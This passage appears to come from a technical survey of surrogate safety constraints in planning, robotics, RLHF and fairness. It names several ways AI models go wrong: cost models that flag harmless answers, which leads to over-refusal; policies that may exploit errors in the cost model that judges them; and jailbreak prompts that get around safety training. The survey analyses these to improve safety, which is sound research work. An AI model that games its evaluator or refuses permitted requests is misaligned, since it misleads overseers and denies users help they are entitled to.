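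Their solution adds one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the system first leaves the safe region. The planner penalizes a failure only once, however long it lasts, so the average penalty is proportional to the exact probability of failure. This is the budget method from reinforcement learning with only two budget values. It is also slightly faster than the method by Ono and colleagues, because the planner only has to work out once what to do after a failure. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) finds an exact solution with two linear programs.

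One bit is enough because failure here means entering an unsafe state. If failure meant overspending a budget, the state would also have to record the amount spent, and the hardness results for budgets would apply again.

On a task in which a vehicle had to stay out of a forbidden area with a probability of 60%, the exact method found a policy with a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the expected count of unsafe steps. But Schmid and colleagues call the behavior of the exact policies "controversial". After the first failure, safety no longer affects the score, so the vehicle drives straight on through the forbidden area and the fishing fleet catches all the remaining fish. A vehicle penalized for every unsafe step leaves the area as fast as it can. If long failures are worse than short ones, the expected count therefore includes a relevant factor, the length of the failure, that the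 stated target leaves out.

The expected number of unsafe steps can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy fails at the first of three steps in 10% of runs and stays unsafe, while another fails only at the last step but does so in 20% of runs. The expected counts are 0.3 and 0.2, so the planner chooses the policy that fails twice as often, however large the penalty on unsafe steps. Because the approximation is conservative, any policy it accepts meets the target, but the planner may not find the safest one.

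### What discounting does to the bound

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) examine when a limit on total cost implies a limit on the probability of failure. They start from the tightened limit that Paternain and colleagues used. If the permitted failure probability is $\delta$, this limit allows an average of $\delta$ unsafe steps per episode, or $\delta/n$ per step in an episode of $n$ steps.

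With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, late failures count for less and the guarantee weakens to

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1, but with discounting it grows quickly as episodes get longer. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.1$ and episodes of 500 steps. This gives $\kappa \approx 30$ and a bound of 3, which guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. For their drone, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 115.

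Discounting therefore turns a conservative approximation into one that is neither consistently stricter nor consistently looser than the target. With the humanoid's settings, the discounted limit accepts a policy that is unsafe in the last two steps of every episode. It rejects one that is unsafe only in the first step of 5% of episodes, which the target would allow. Dividing the allowance $\delta/n$ by $\kappa$ would restore the guarantee, but Mestres and colleagues did not do this in their experiments, and they kept discounting because it worked better in practice. Discounting probably affects training less than the formula implies, because their software averages discounted costs over segments of 24 or 32 steps that can begin anywhere in an episode, so late failures still count.

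The robots did well on the original target, the share of episodes with at least one violation. On a squatting task, the humanoid had fewer violations and a higher reward than with Constrained Policy Optimization. Compared with a learned multiplier, it had fewer violations and about the same reward. A fixed penalty did as well, but only with the right weight, which varied by task. The drone avoided obstacles with a low violation rate throughout training, and its reward was comparable to a standard algorithm's with safety penalties. The trained policies also worked on the physical robots.

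Mestres and colleagues also extended their theory to the exact probability of failure, but training on it tended to stall. They suggest the signal may be too sparse, since each episode gives only one yes-or-no result. So the exact definition is as easy to optimize as the surrogate when a planner has a model with a manageable number of states, but apparently not when a neural network learns by trial and error.

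### A separate worst case for every step

Planners often have only estimates of the transition probabilities. A robust Markov decision process replaces each estimate with a range of possible values and evaluates a policy by its result under the worst model in the resulting set. Iyengar (2002) proved in *Robust dynamic programming* that the main results of dynamic programming carry over if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary within their range independently of the others. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published a similar result in 2005. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that for general sets, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard. Shapiro (2014) defines rectangularity directly as the property that lets a planner break a robust problem down over time.

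Suppose a delivery drone has to fly east and then back west in a steady wind of unknown direction. A wind that helps on one flight hinders on the other, so the two flights succeed with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, where $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The round trip succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$, which falls to its minimum of 0.16 at either end of the range. A rectangular set drops the link between the flights, so each can have its own worst case. This gives a round-trip success probability of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, which no wind could produce.

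Dynamic programming needs this simplification because it works backwards. It starts with the flight home and finds a worst case of 0.2, which requires $q = 0.8$. It then finds a worst case of 0.2 for the outward flight, which requires $q = 0.2$. Detecting the contradiction would require keeping track of the value of $q$ behind each earlier result. The error also compounds, so if the wind stays the same for three round trips, the true worst case is 64 times the rectangular one.

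If the drone's owner requires a success probability of at least 10%, a planner using the rectangular calculation will reject a flight that meets the requirement whatever the wind. The consequences can be worse when the planner uses the calculation to choose between options. Suppose a van could make the same delivery with a known success probability of 10%. The planner would pick the van because the calculation is too pessimistic about the drone, even though the drone is more reliable in any wind.

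Rectangular sets are more defensible when the uncertainties are unrelated, for instance when engineers estimated each probability from separate data. Even then, the planner assumes every estimate is off in the worst direction at once. If two independent estimates each have a 5% chance of being too high by more than their margin of error, there is only a 0.25% chance that both are. Paternain and colleagues object to worst-case planning in general because it tends to produce policies too cautious for average conditions and makes the trade-off between safety and performance hard to control.

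An engineer can limit the damage by using the rectangular set only to propose policies. With a single shared unknown such as the wind, the engineer can then evaluate each policy for many values of $q$ to find its true worst case. This becomes impractical with many shared unknowns, and it cannot recover a good policy that was never proposed.

### Safety as being able to return

In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a definition of safety for robots that explore unfamiliar places. Standard exploration methods assume that a robot can eventually get from any state to any other, but a rover that has driven into a crater may never get out. Moldovan and Abbeel required that the robot always be able to return to its starting point with at least a given probability.

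"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proves that it is NP-hard to enforce exactly a requirement that a rover be able to return home with at least a given probability. The rover doesn't know the terrain, so it has to find one plan that works on enough of the possible maps. Planning with a single map that averages the possibilities is easier, but it can overestimate the chance of returning. Suppose the way home leads up a slope that the rover can climb on 90% of the possible maps and can never climb on the others. The true chance of returning is 0.9. On the averaged map, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 regardless of earlier failures, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home.

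The planner can safely use the averaged map if it subtracts a correction at each step. For one attempt at the slope, the averaged map is off by 0.1 with probability 0.9 and by 0.9 with probability 0.1, so the correction is the average error, 0.18. The rover needs about 1.11 attempts on the averaged map, so the total correction is 0.2 and the estimated chance of returning is 80%. If the requirement is 85%, the planner rejects a trip that has a 90% chance of return. Moldovan and Abbeel optimized a stricter condition of this kind, which accepts only some of the safe plans but is efficient to compute. Their planner still explored better than classical methods in experiments that included simulated Martian terrain.

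Ray and colleagues, who created Safety Gym, object to defining safety as reversibility. They accept reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some robots, but point out that it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. Removing a tumour is irreversible, and a probe sent to land on a comet may be unable to take off again. The definition can also miss harm. If the state describes only the robot's position, a robot that knocks someone over and drives home has met the requirement. The computable condition is a conservative approximation of being able to return, but this does not correct the mismatch between being able to return and avoiding harm, since a robot can do either without the other.

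### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function checks each action just before a machine carries it out. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the machine's state $x$ that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. For many machines, the rate of change of the state is linear in the control input $u$, such as the forces of the motors. The rate of change of $h$, written $\dot h$, is then linear in $u$ too. The controller requires

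$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the machine never leaves the safe region.

Another program, such as a learned policy, proposes an input $u_{\text{prop}}$. The controller then looks for the permitted input closest to it:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

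This is a quadratic program, a convex problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. It has only as many variables as the robot has inputs, so the robot can solve it hundreds of times a second. Wachi and colleagues relate barrier functions to constraints that must hold at every step with probability one.

The condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot sets its speed directly, can stop at once and must not hit a wall. If $h$ is the distance to the wall and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 2 m/s when it is 2 metres away. Moving at 5 m/s for another tenth of a second would be safe, since the robot would still be 1.5 metres from the wall, but the controller rejects it. With a top speed of 5 m/s, the robot needs at least 4.9 seconds to get from 10 metres to 10 centimetres under the condition, compared with 2.0 seconds without it.

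The designer can recover most of this time by raising $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$, the approach takes 2.3 seconds, and the robot still cannot hit the wall. But $\alpha$ has a limit because real controllers act at intervals. If the robot updates its speed every tenth of a second and $\alpha$ is above 10, it can travel more than the remaining distance before the next update. Engineers can loosen the rule up to this limit without losing the guarantee.

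The choice of $h$ can also rule out safe actions. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If the designer assumes only 5 m/s² to allow for wet roads, the controller intervenes at 40 metres in all weather. For complicated machines, nobody may know the full set of states from which the machine can stay safe, so designers settle for a smaller set they can describe.

Mestres and colleagues add that filters of this kind do not directly address the problem of finding the best policy under a safety constraint. A filter makes the smallest correction at each moment, which can be a poor plan overall. A robot that heads straight for the centre of a round pillar may stop in front of it, because the filter removes its motion towards the pillar and no other motion is left. Mestres and colleagues' training method applies a similar idea to learning. It picks the parameter update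 closest to the usual one among those that do not let the expected cost approach its limit too quickly.

### Loosening a rule that is too strict

When a conservative rule is too restrictive, raising its threshold can leave it with no useful guarantee. In the ditch example, if every failure lasts 50 steps, raising the limit from 0.05 to 2.5 expected unsafe steps allows failures in 5% of runs, as the owners wanted. But a policy whose failures last one step could fail in every run and still stay within the new limit.

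It is safer to raise the threshold while checking the probability of failure itself. Schmid and colleagues did this for a second vehicle task. With a very lax requirement of 10% safety, limiting the expected count gave a cost of 4,113. Keeping the same kind of policy but adjusting the penalty until the true probability of safety reached 10% reduced the cost to 3,330, while optimizing the exact probability reduced it to 1,522. Raising the threshold therefore recovered only about 30% of the lost performance in this task, where the surrogate also led to the wrong policies. In the fishing task, the same adjustment produced a workable policy where the original limit had allowed none. That policy caught 122 units of fish, compared with 130 for the exact method.

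There is little evidence on how often engineers loosen conservative rules in practice. In one instance, Mestres and colleagues keep discounting without the matching correction, though they openly state how this affects the guarantee. One reason to loosen a conservative rule is that it can leave no acceptable policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that their tightened limit has a solution if some policy fails with probability at most $\delta/n$, which is 0.05% for a 5% limit over 100 steps.

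People at least tend to notice when a safety definition is too strict. The planner by Ono and colleagues reports when it finds no feasible policy, and owners can see that a robot is slow or a catch is small. A definition that is too weak is harder to notice, because the rewards look good until someone measures the failures.

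## Average harmfulness limits in training language models

Developers first train a language model to predict existing text. They then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person chooses the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $R$. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores, a rule called the Bradley–Terry model:

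$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}.$$

An answer that scores two points more than another should win about 88% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, while a penalty for departing from the original model keeps it from producing odd text that happens to score well. The language model is the policy, and each complete answer can count as a single action.

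A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, refusing a question about weapons is harmless but unhelpful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two and treated harmlessness as a constraint.

### From every answer to the average answer

In Safe RLHF, annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks higher for helpfulness but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

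The labels give the cost scale a fixed zero. Rankings alone cannot do this, because adding 10 to every cost leaves the differences unchanged. The training procedure treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero, so harmful answers should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a strict constraint. The language model should earn the highest expected reward subject to

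$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ it may give.}$$

They then remark that guaranteeing safety for all possible answers is "not straightforward using RL methods", and replace the constraint with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

They call this a surrogate. The developer chooses the margin $d$, which is meant to control the probability of harmful answers. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

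The stated reason is sound for guarantees. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token answers, so nobody can check them all. But training needs only a quantity the algorithm can estimate from sampled answers, and the average of $C$ is one of many such quantities.

A limit on average harmfulness is also weak. Because $C$ can be negative, answers with negative costs can offset answers with positive ones, so a limit of zero no longer rules out violations. The margin $d$ gives only limited control over the probability of harm. Suppose no answer can have a cost below $-20$ and the developer sets $d = 5$. Almost 75% of answers can then be slightly harmful, as long as the other 25% have a cost of $-20$. If costs have no lower bound, the margin provides no guarantee about how many answers are harmful.

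### How very safe answers offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of $-10$ and 5. The average is $-2.5$, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its answers are unsafe. The average limit therefore relaxes the strict constraint.

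The problem affects training as well as the final check. Once the average is below the limit, the multiplier falls and training mostly optimizes helpfulness. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, though it gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

A limit on average harmfulness can lead researchers to prefer the less safe of two models. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained versions of Llama-2-7B with different fixed penalties for harmfulness and sampled five answers to each of 2,000 prompts.

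| Price on cost | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

With a limit of zero, Liu and colleagues judge the second version optimal because it earns more reward and meets the limit. If the spreads are standard deviations and costs roughly follow a normal distribution, about 22% of the first version's answers are unsafe, compared with about 49% of the second's. Liu and colleagues note that their objective focuses more on the expected cost than on its variance.

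### Counting only positive costs

The remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. In the two-prompt example the costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 breaks the limit. In general, the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C(x,y))\big] \le 0$$

holds only if unsafe answers have probability zero. For the prompts in the dataset, this restores the strict constraint from which Dai and colleagues started, and it is still an average that an algorithm can estimate from samples.

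In each training batch, RePO trains only for helpfulness on the answers that the cost model scores as safe. On the others, it weighs helpfulness against cost, using a weight $\lambda$ on cost that rises in proportion to the average positive cost and never falls.

Peng and colleagues do not treat $\lambda$ as a Lagrange multiplier. They argue that ordinary duality is very likely to fail because the strict constraint need not satisfy Slater's condition, which the zero-gap theorem requires.

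A formula in Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, helps to show what goes wrong. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for departing from it. At a fixed price $\lambda$, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

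This suits an average limit well. Each value of the multiplier has exactly one best policy, and that policy's average harmfulness falls smoothly as the multiplier rises, so there are none of the ties that can make a multiplier method alternate between policies.

For the strict limit, $\max(0,C)$ replaces $C$ in the formula. If a safe answer and an unsafe answer with $C = 5$ are equally helpful and equally likely at the start, and $\beta = 1$, the unsafe answer has a probability of 0.67% at a penalty weight of 1 and 0.0045% at a weight of 2. Raising the weight further lowers this probability but never brings it to zero, so no finite weight meets the strict limit exactly.

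In practice, Peng and colleagues cap $\lambda$ to stop it from growing too fast. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, RePO applies a fixed penalty to positive costs, and a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh the penalty for an unsafe answer. Training therefore favours safety strongly but does not enforce the strict constraint.

### Results on two small models

The table gives Peng and colleagues' main results for Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The starting Llama model had already been trained on examples of good answers. SACPO, another method that limits average cost, trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. Changes in reward are relative to the starting model.

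| Model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, start | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
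| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, but the cost model classified 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers as unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's. RePO also slightly raised the reward on both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. According to Peng and colleagues, the main difference between the two algorithms is that RePO ignores negative costs. The stricter definition therefore seems to have been about as easy to train for as the average limit, at least on these models.

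Several things weaken this evidence. RePO trained against the same cost model that later judged its answers, so it may have learned to give answers that the model wrongly scores as safe. GPT-4 is a more independent judge, but it rated answers to a different mix of prompts, so the drop from 96.08% to 72.03% could come from harder prompts as well as a stricter judge. The judges also disagree on Alpaca-7B, where the cost model rates Safe RLHF above SACPO and GPT-4 does the reverse. For that model, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with published versions trained by other teams, so some of the difference may be due to tuning.

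On Llama3.2-3B, SACPO's average cost was 4.12, which exceeds even the average limit, so its poor result is weak evidence about how good that limit is as a definition. Both models, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, are far smaller than current leading models. Larger models might have fewer unsafe answers to remove, or might be better at finding errors in the cost model.

### A confident bound on the wrong quantity

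Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average limit and deal with a different weakness. A trained model may appear to meet the limit only because of the particular prompts in the sample. Their method, HC-RLHF, reserves some prompts for a final test. During training, it adds a margin to the average cost that grows with the standard deviation of the costs. It then runs the finished model on the $m$ reserved prompts and calculates

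$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, this bound is at or above the true average. If it exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model at all.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit on average harmfulness. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur about 4% of the time. The researchers also tested several limits on Llama3.2-3B, with one run for each. Both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and preferred HC-RLHF on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29, with the rest rated as ties.

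The extra confidence applies only to the average. Suppose a model has an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, like the one that Liu and colleagues preferred. On 4,000 reserved prompts, the number used in the Llama experiment, the 90% bound is about −0.24. The model passes a limit of zero, although nearly half its answers may be unsafe. A larger test makes the model more certain to pass, since the bound moves closer to the average.

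Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the data. People who try to get around a model's safety training will send different kinds, and some developers address this problem with adversarial training.

### Comparing whole distributions

A more ambitious alternative controls every part of the cost distribution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, start from first-order stochastic dominance. In their setting, it requires that for every cost level, the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed that level. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of answers stays at or below. The condition is then

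$$Q_{\text{new}}(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model can't meet this standard by making its safe answers safer while its worst answers get worse. But the standard is relative to a reference model, so if that model gives unsafe answers 45% of the time, as in the paper's experiments, the new model can do so too and still meet it.

Dominance is hard to optimize directly, and often neither of two models dominates the other. The paper's method, RAD, therefore requires a minimum total improvement $\kappa$:

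$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

A further approximation smooths this integral so that it has a useful gradient.

The integral counts improvements and ignores deteriorations, so a high value does not establish dominance, as the paper acknowledges. In this form the condition is even weaker than a limit on the average. The fall in average cost equals the total improvement minus the total deterioration, so any model that lowers the average by $\kappa$ meets the condition, as do some models that raise it. Suppose half the reference model's answers cost −10 and half cost 5, while half the new model's answers cost −30 and half cost 35. The total improvement is 10, which satisfies $\kappa = 10$, but the average has risen from −2.5 to 2.5 and the unsafe answers are much worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that deteriorations typically shrink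 towards zero as training converges, so actual models may not behave like this, but the protection would then come from the training process rather than the constraint.

RAD can also give some parts of the distribution more weight. When it weighted all parts equally on Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 92% of its answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. When it gave weight only to the worst outcomes, as in CVaR, the share rose to 97%.

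The CVaR version gave fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF even though its average cost was higher, which is good evidence that average cost is a poor guide to safety. But the CVaR version was also less helpful, according to the reward model.

The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. These shares varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. A version with weights that rise exponentially towards the worst outcomes did better, winning 28.0% of comparisons and losing 19.9%.

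### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only when the average cost exceeds a limit $d$. Like RePO, their method (CS-RLHF) replaces negative values with zero, but it does so after averaging:

$$\text{CS-RLHF: } \lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C]-d\big), \qquad \text{RePO: } \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C)\big].$$

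In the two-prompt example with a limit of zero, the penalty is zero for CS-RLHF and $2.5\lambda$ for RePO. The order of the two operations thus determines whether safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a limit on each answer would mean optimizing the worst violation, which they consider brittle. RePO avoids this by averaging the violations instead.

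CS-RLHF protects against offsetting differently, through its cost model. The model scores each answer between 0 and 1, with safe answers near 0, so a very safe answer can offset little harm in other answers. If the average must be at most 0.1, for example, no more than 20% of answers can score above 0.5. Safe RLHF's scores are unbounded, so limiting their average does not cap the share of high-scoring answers in this way.

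The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem that applies when the penalty $\lambda$ is at least the largest possible reward divided by the permitted excess $\epsilon$. For rewards up to 10 and an excess of 0.01, the penalty must be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty and do not calculate the largest reward, so the theorem does not cover the models they trained.

People compared the answers of CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of the comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training), CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, Pandit and colleagues used CS-RLHF's own cost model to judge the jailbreak answers. They also changed the penalty and the cost model together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

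### What a strict limit inherits from its cost model

All these constraints limit a network's estimate of harm, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says that nobody can pick a lock without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this harmless response 0.80, well into the unsafe range. It also gave 0.70 to a response that refused to help someone break into government databases and warned that doing so was "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to keywords instead of meaning.

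They also identify a structural cause. When the training procedure compares two harmless answers, it still raises the cost of the less harmless one. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. The imbalance grows with the number of answers.

They measured the effect with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The score reflects how often a judge finds that a model correctly answered or refused. Human judges gave Safe RLHF's answers a score of 0.89 and CS-RLHF's answers 0.92. Safe RLHF's cost model gave the same two sets of answers 0.07 and 0.32.

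In another test, Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. Peng and colleagues had found that a Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.58% of the Safe RLHF model's answers as safe. The prompts were different, but a gap this large suggests that the share of answers rated safe means little without the details of the test.

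Errors of this kind do more damage under a strict limit, which trains the model to stop giving the lockpick answer and every other harmless answer that the cost model misjudges. Under an average limit, the model can keep giving the lockpick answer if other answers have low enough costs. An average limit therefore has some advantage when the cost model raises many false alarms. It doesn't help with the opposite error, because a harmful answer with a negative cost satisfies both kinds of limit and, under an average limit, offsets the costs of other harmful answers.

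CS-RLHF trains its cost model only on labels of safe or unsafe, which removes the conflict with rankings. But these labels also omit information, such as whether a reply is true. When asked how to launder money through a business, a model trained with CS-RLHF replied that this was not possible because it is illegal. The paper counts this false reply as safe.

Some of the other methods have the reverse problem. HC-RLHF and RAD train their cost models on rankings alone, without the labels that set the zero point. A ranking shows which answer is worse but not whether either is acceptable, so their limits of 0 or −10 have no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Better statistics cannot fix this, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

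SafeDPO, a method by Kim and colleagues, does not use a cost model. According to *BSO* (2026), it edits the preference data by swapping the labels wherever people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so that the safe answer is always marked as preferred. The language model then learns directly from the edited pairs. Because the method does not add up harmfulness across answers, safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones, but it also has no stated limit against which anyone could check the result.

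The average limit remains in use despite these objections. The 2026 paper on Lagrangian reward augmentation applies it without retraining the language model. The model generates several answers, and the system selects the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$, where the weight $\lambda$ is calibrated on a small set of prompts. In that paper's comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods, including SafeDPO.

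The same paper gives a reason to be careful about using language models as judges. Across the methods tested, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues infer that GPT tends to merge the two into a general judgment of quality. If GPT-4 does the same, its preference for RePO may partly reflect better answers rather than safer ones.

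### How laboratories report harmlessness

System cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, mostly state harmlessness as a share of test prompts. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* from 2025 gives an "overall harmless response rate" of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on single requests that violate its usage policy. The 2026 cards keep this format. *Section 8*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, gives a rate of 97.84% for that model. This was 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6, so the share of harmful answers nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also reports high harmless response rates, together with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

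These figures average a yes-or-no verdict over prompts, instead of a cost. A very safe answer counts the same as a barely safe one, so it cannot offset an unsafe answer. The share of harmless answers is therefore closer to a chance constraint than to the limit in Safe RLHF. It still ignores severity, since an answer that helps with a minor fraud and one that helps with a mass poisoning each count as one failure. It also depends on which prompts the company chose, and doesn't show how the company trained the model.

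A few statements in the cards come closer to describing a worst case. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This statement concerns the most serious failure testers could find, so it depends on how hard they looked. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

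OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also reports the share of requests refused in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, which was 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For an attacker who can try many prompts, the remaining 8.5% matters more than the average. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same warning could apply to any of these figures.

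## Smooth substitutes for fairness criteria

Fairness researchers often study classifiers that accept or reject people, such as programs that screen loan applications. The classifier gives each applicant $x$ a score $f(x)$ and accepts everyone who scores above zero. Most fairness criteria compare how the classifier treats different groups, such as men and women.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group. In practice, researchers allow a small difference $\tau$ between groups A and B:

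$$\big|P(f(x)>0 \mid A) - P(f(x)>0 \mid B)\big| \le \tau.$$

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) illustrate demographic parity, which compares acceptance rates across groups, with a college that wants a diverse student body. For loans, they suggest equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who should be accepted, such as applicants who would repay. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, and a lender accepts exactly those people. The lender meets equal opportunity because it accepts every good borrower in both groups, but it misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

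Both criteria count decisions, so like other yes-or-no criteria, they have no useful gradient. Raising an applicant's score from −0.40 to −0.39 leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute for the count.

### Comparing average scores

The best-known substitute comes from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*. It limits the covariance between group membership and score. Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ belongs to group A and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar z$ be the average of $z_i$. With $N_A$ and $N_B$ people in the two groups and $N$ in total,

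$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,f(x_i) = \frac{N_A N_B}{N^2}\,\big(\bar f_A - \bar f_B\big),$$

where $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ are the groups' average scores. Limiting the covariance therefore means limiting the difference between average scores.

The reason for this choice was convexity. If the score is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, the difference between average scores is linear in the weights. Lohaus and colleagues note that this gives a fully convex constraint, so training with a standard convex loss remains a convex problem.

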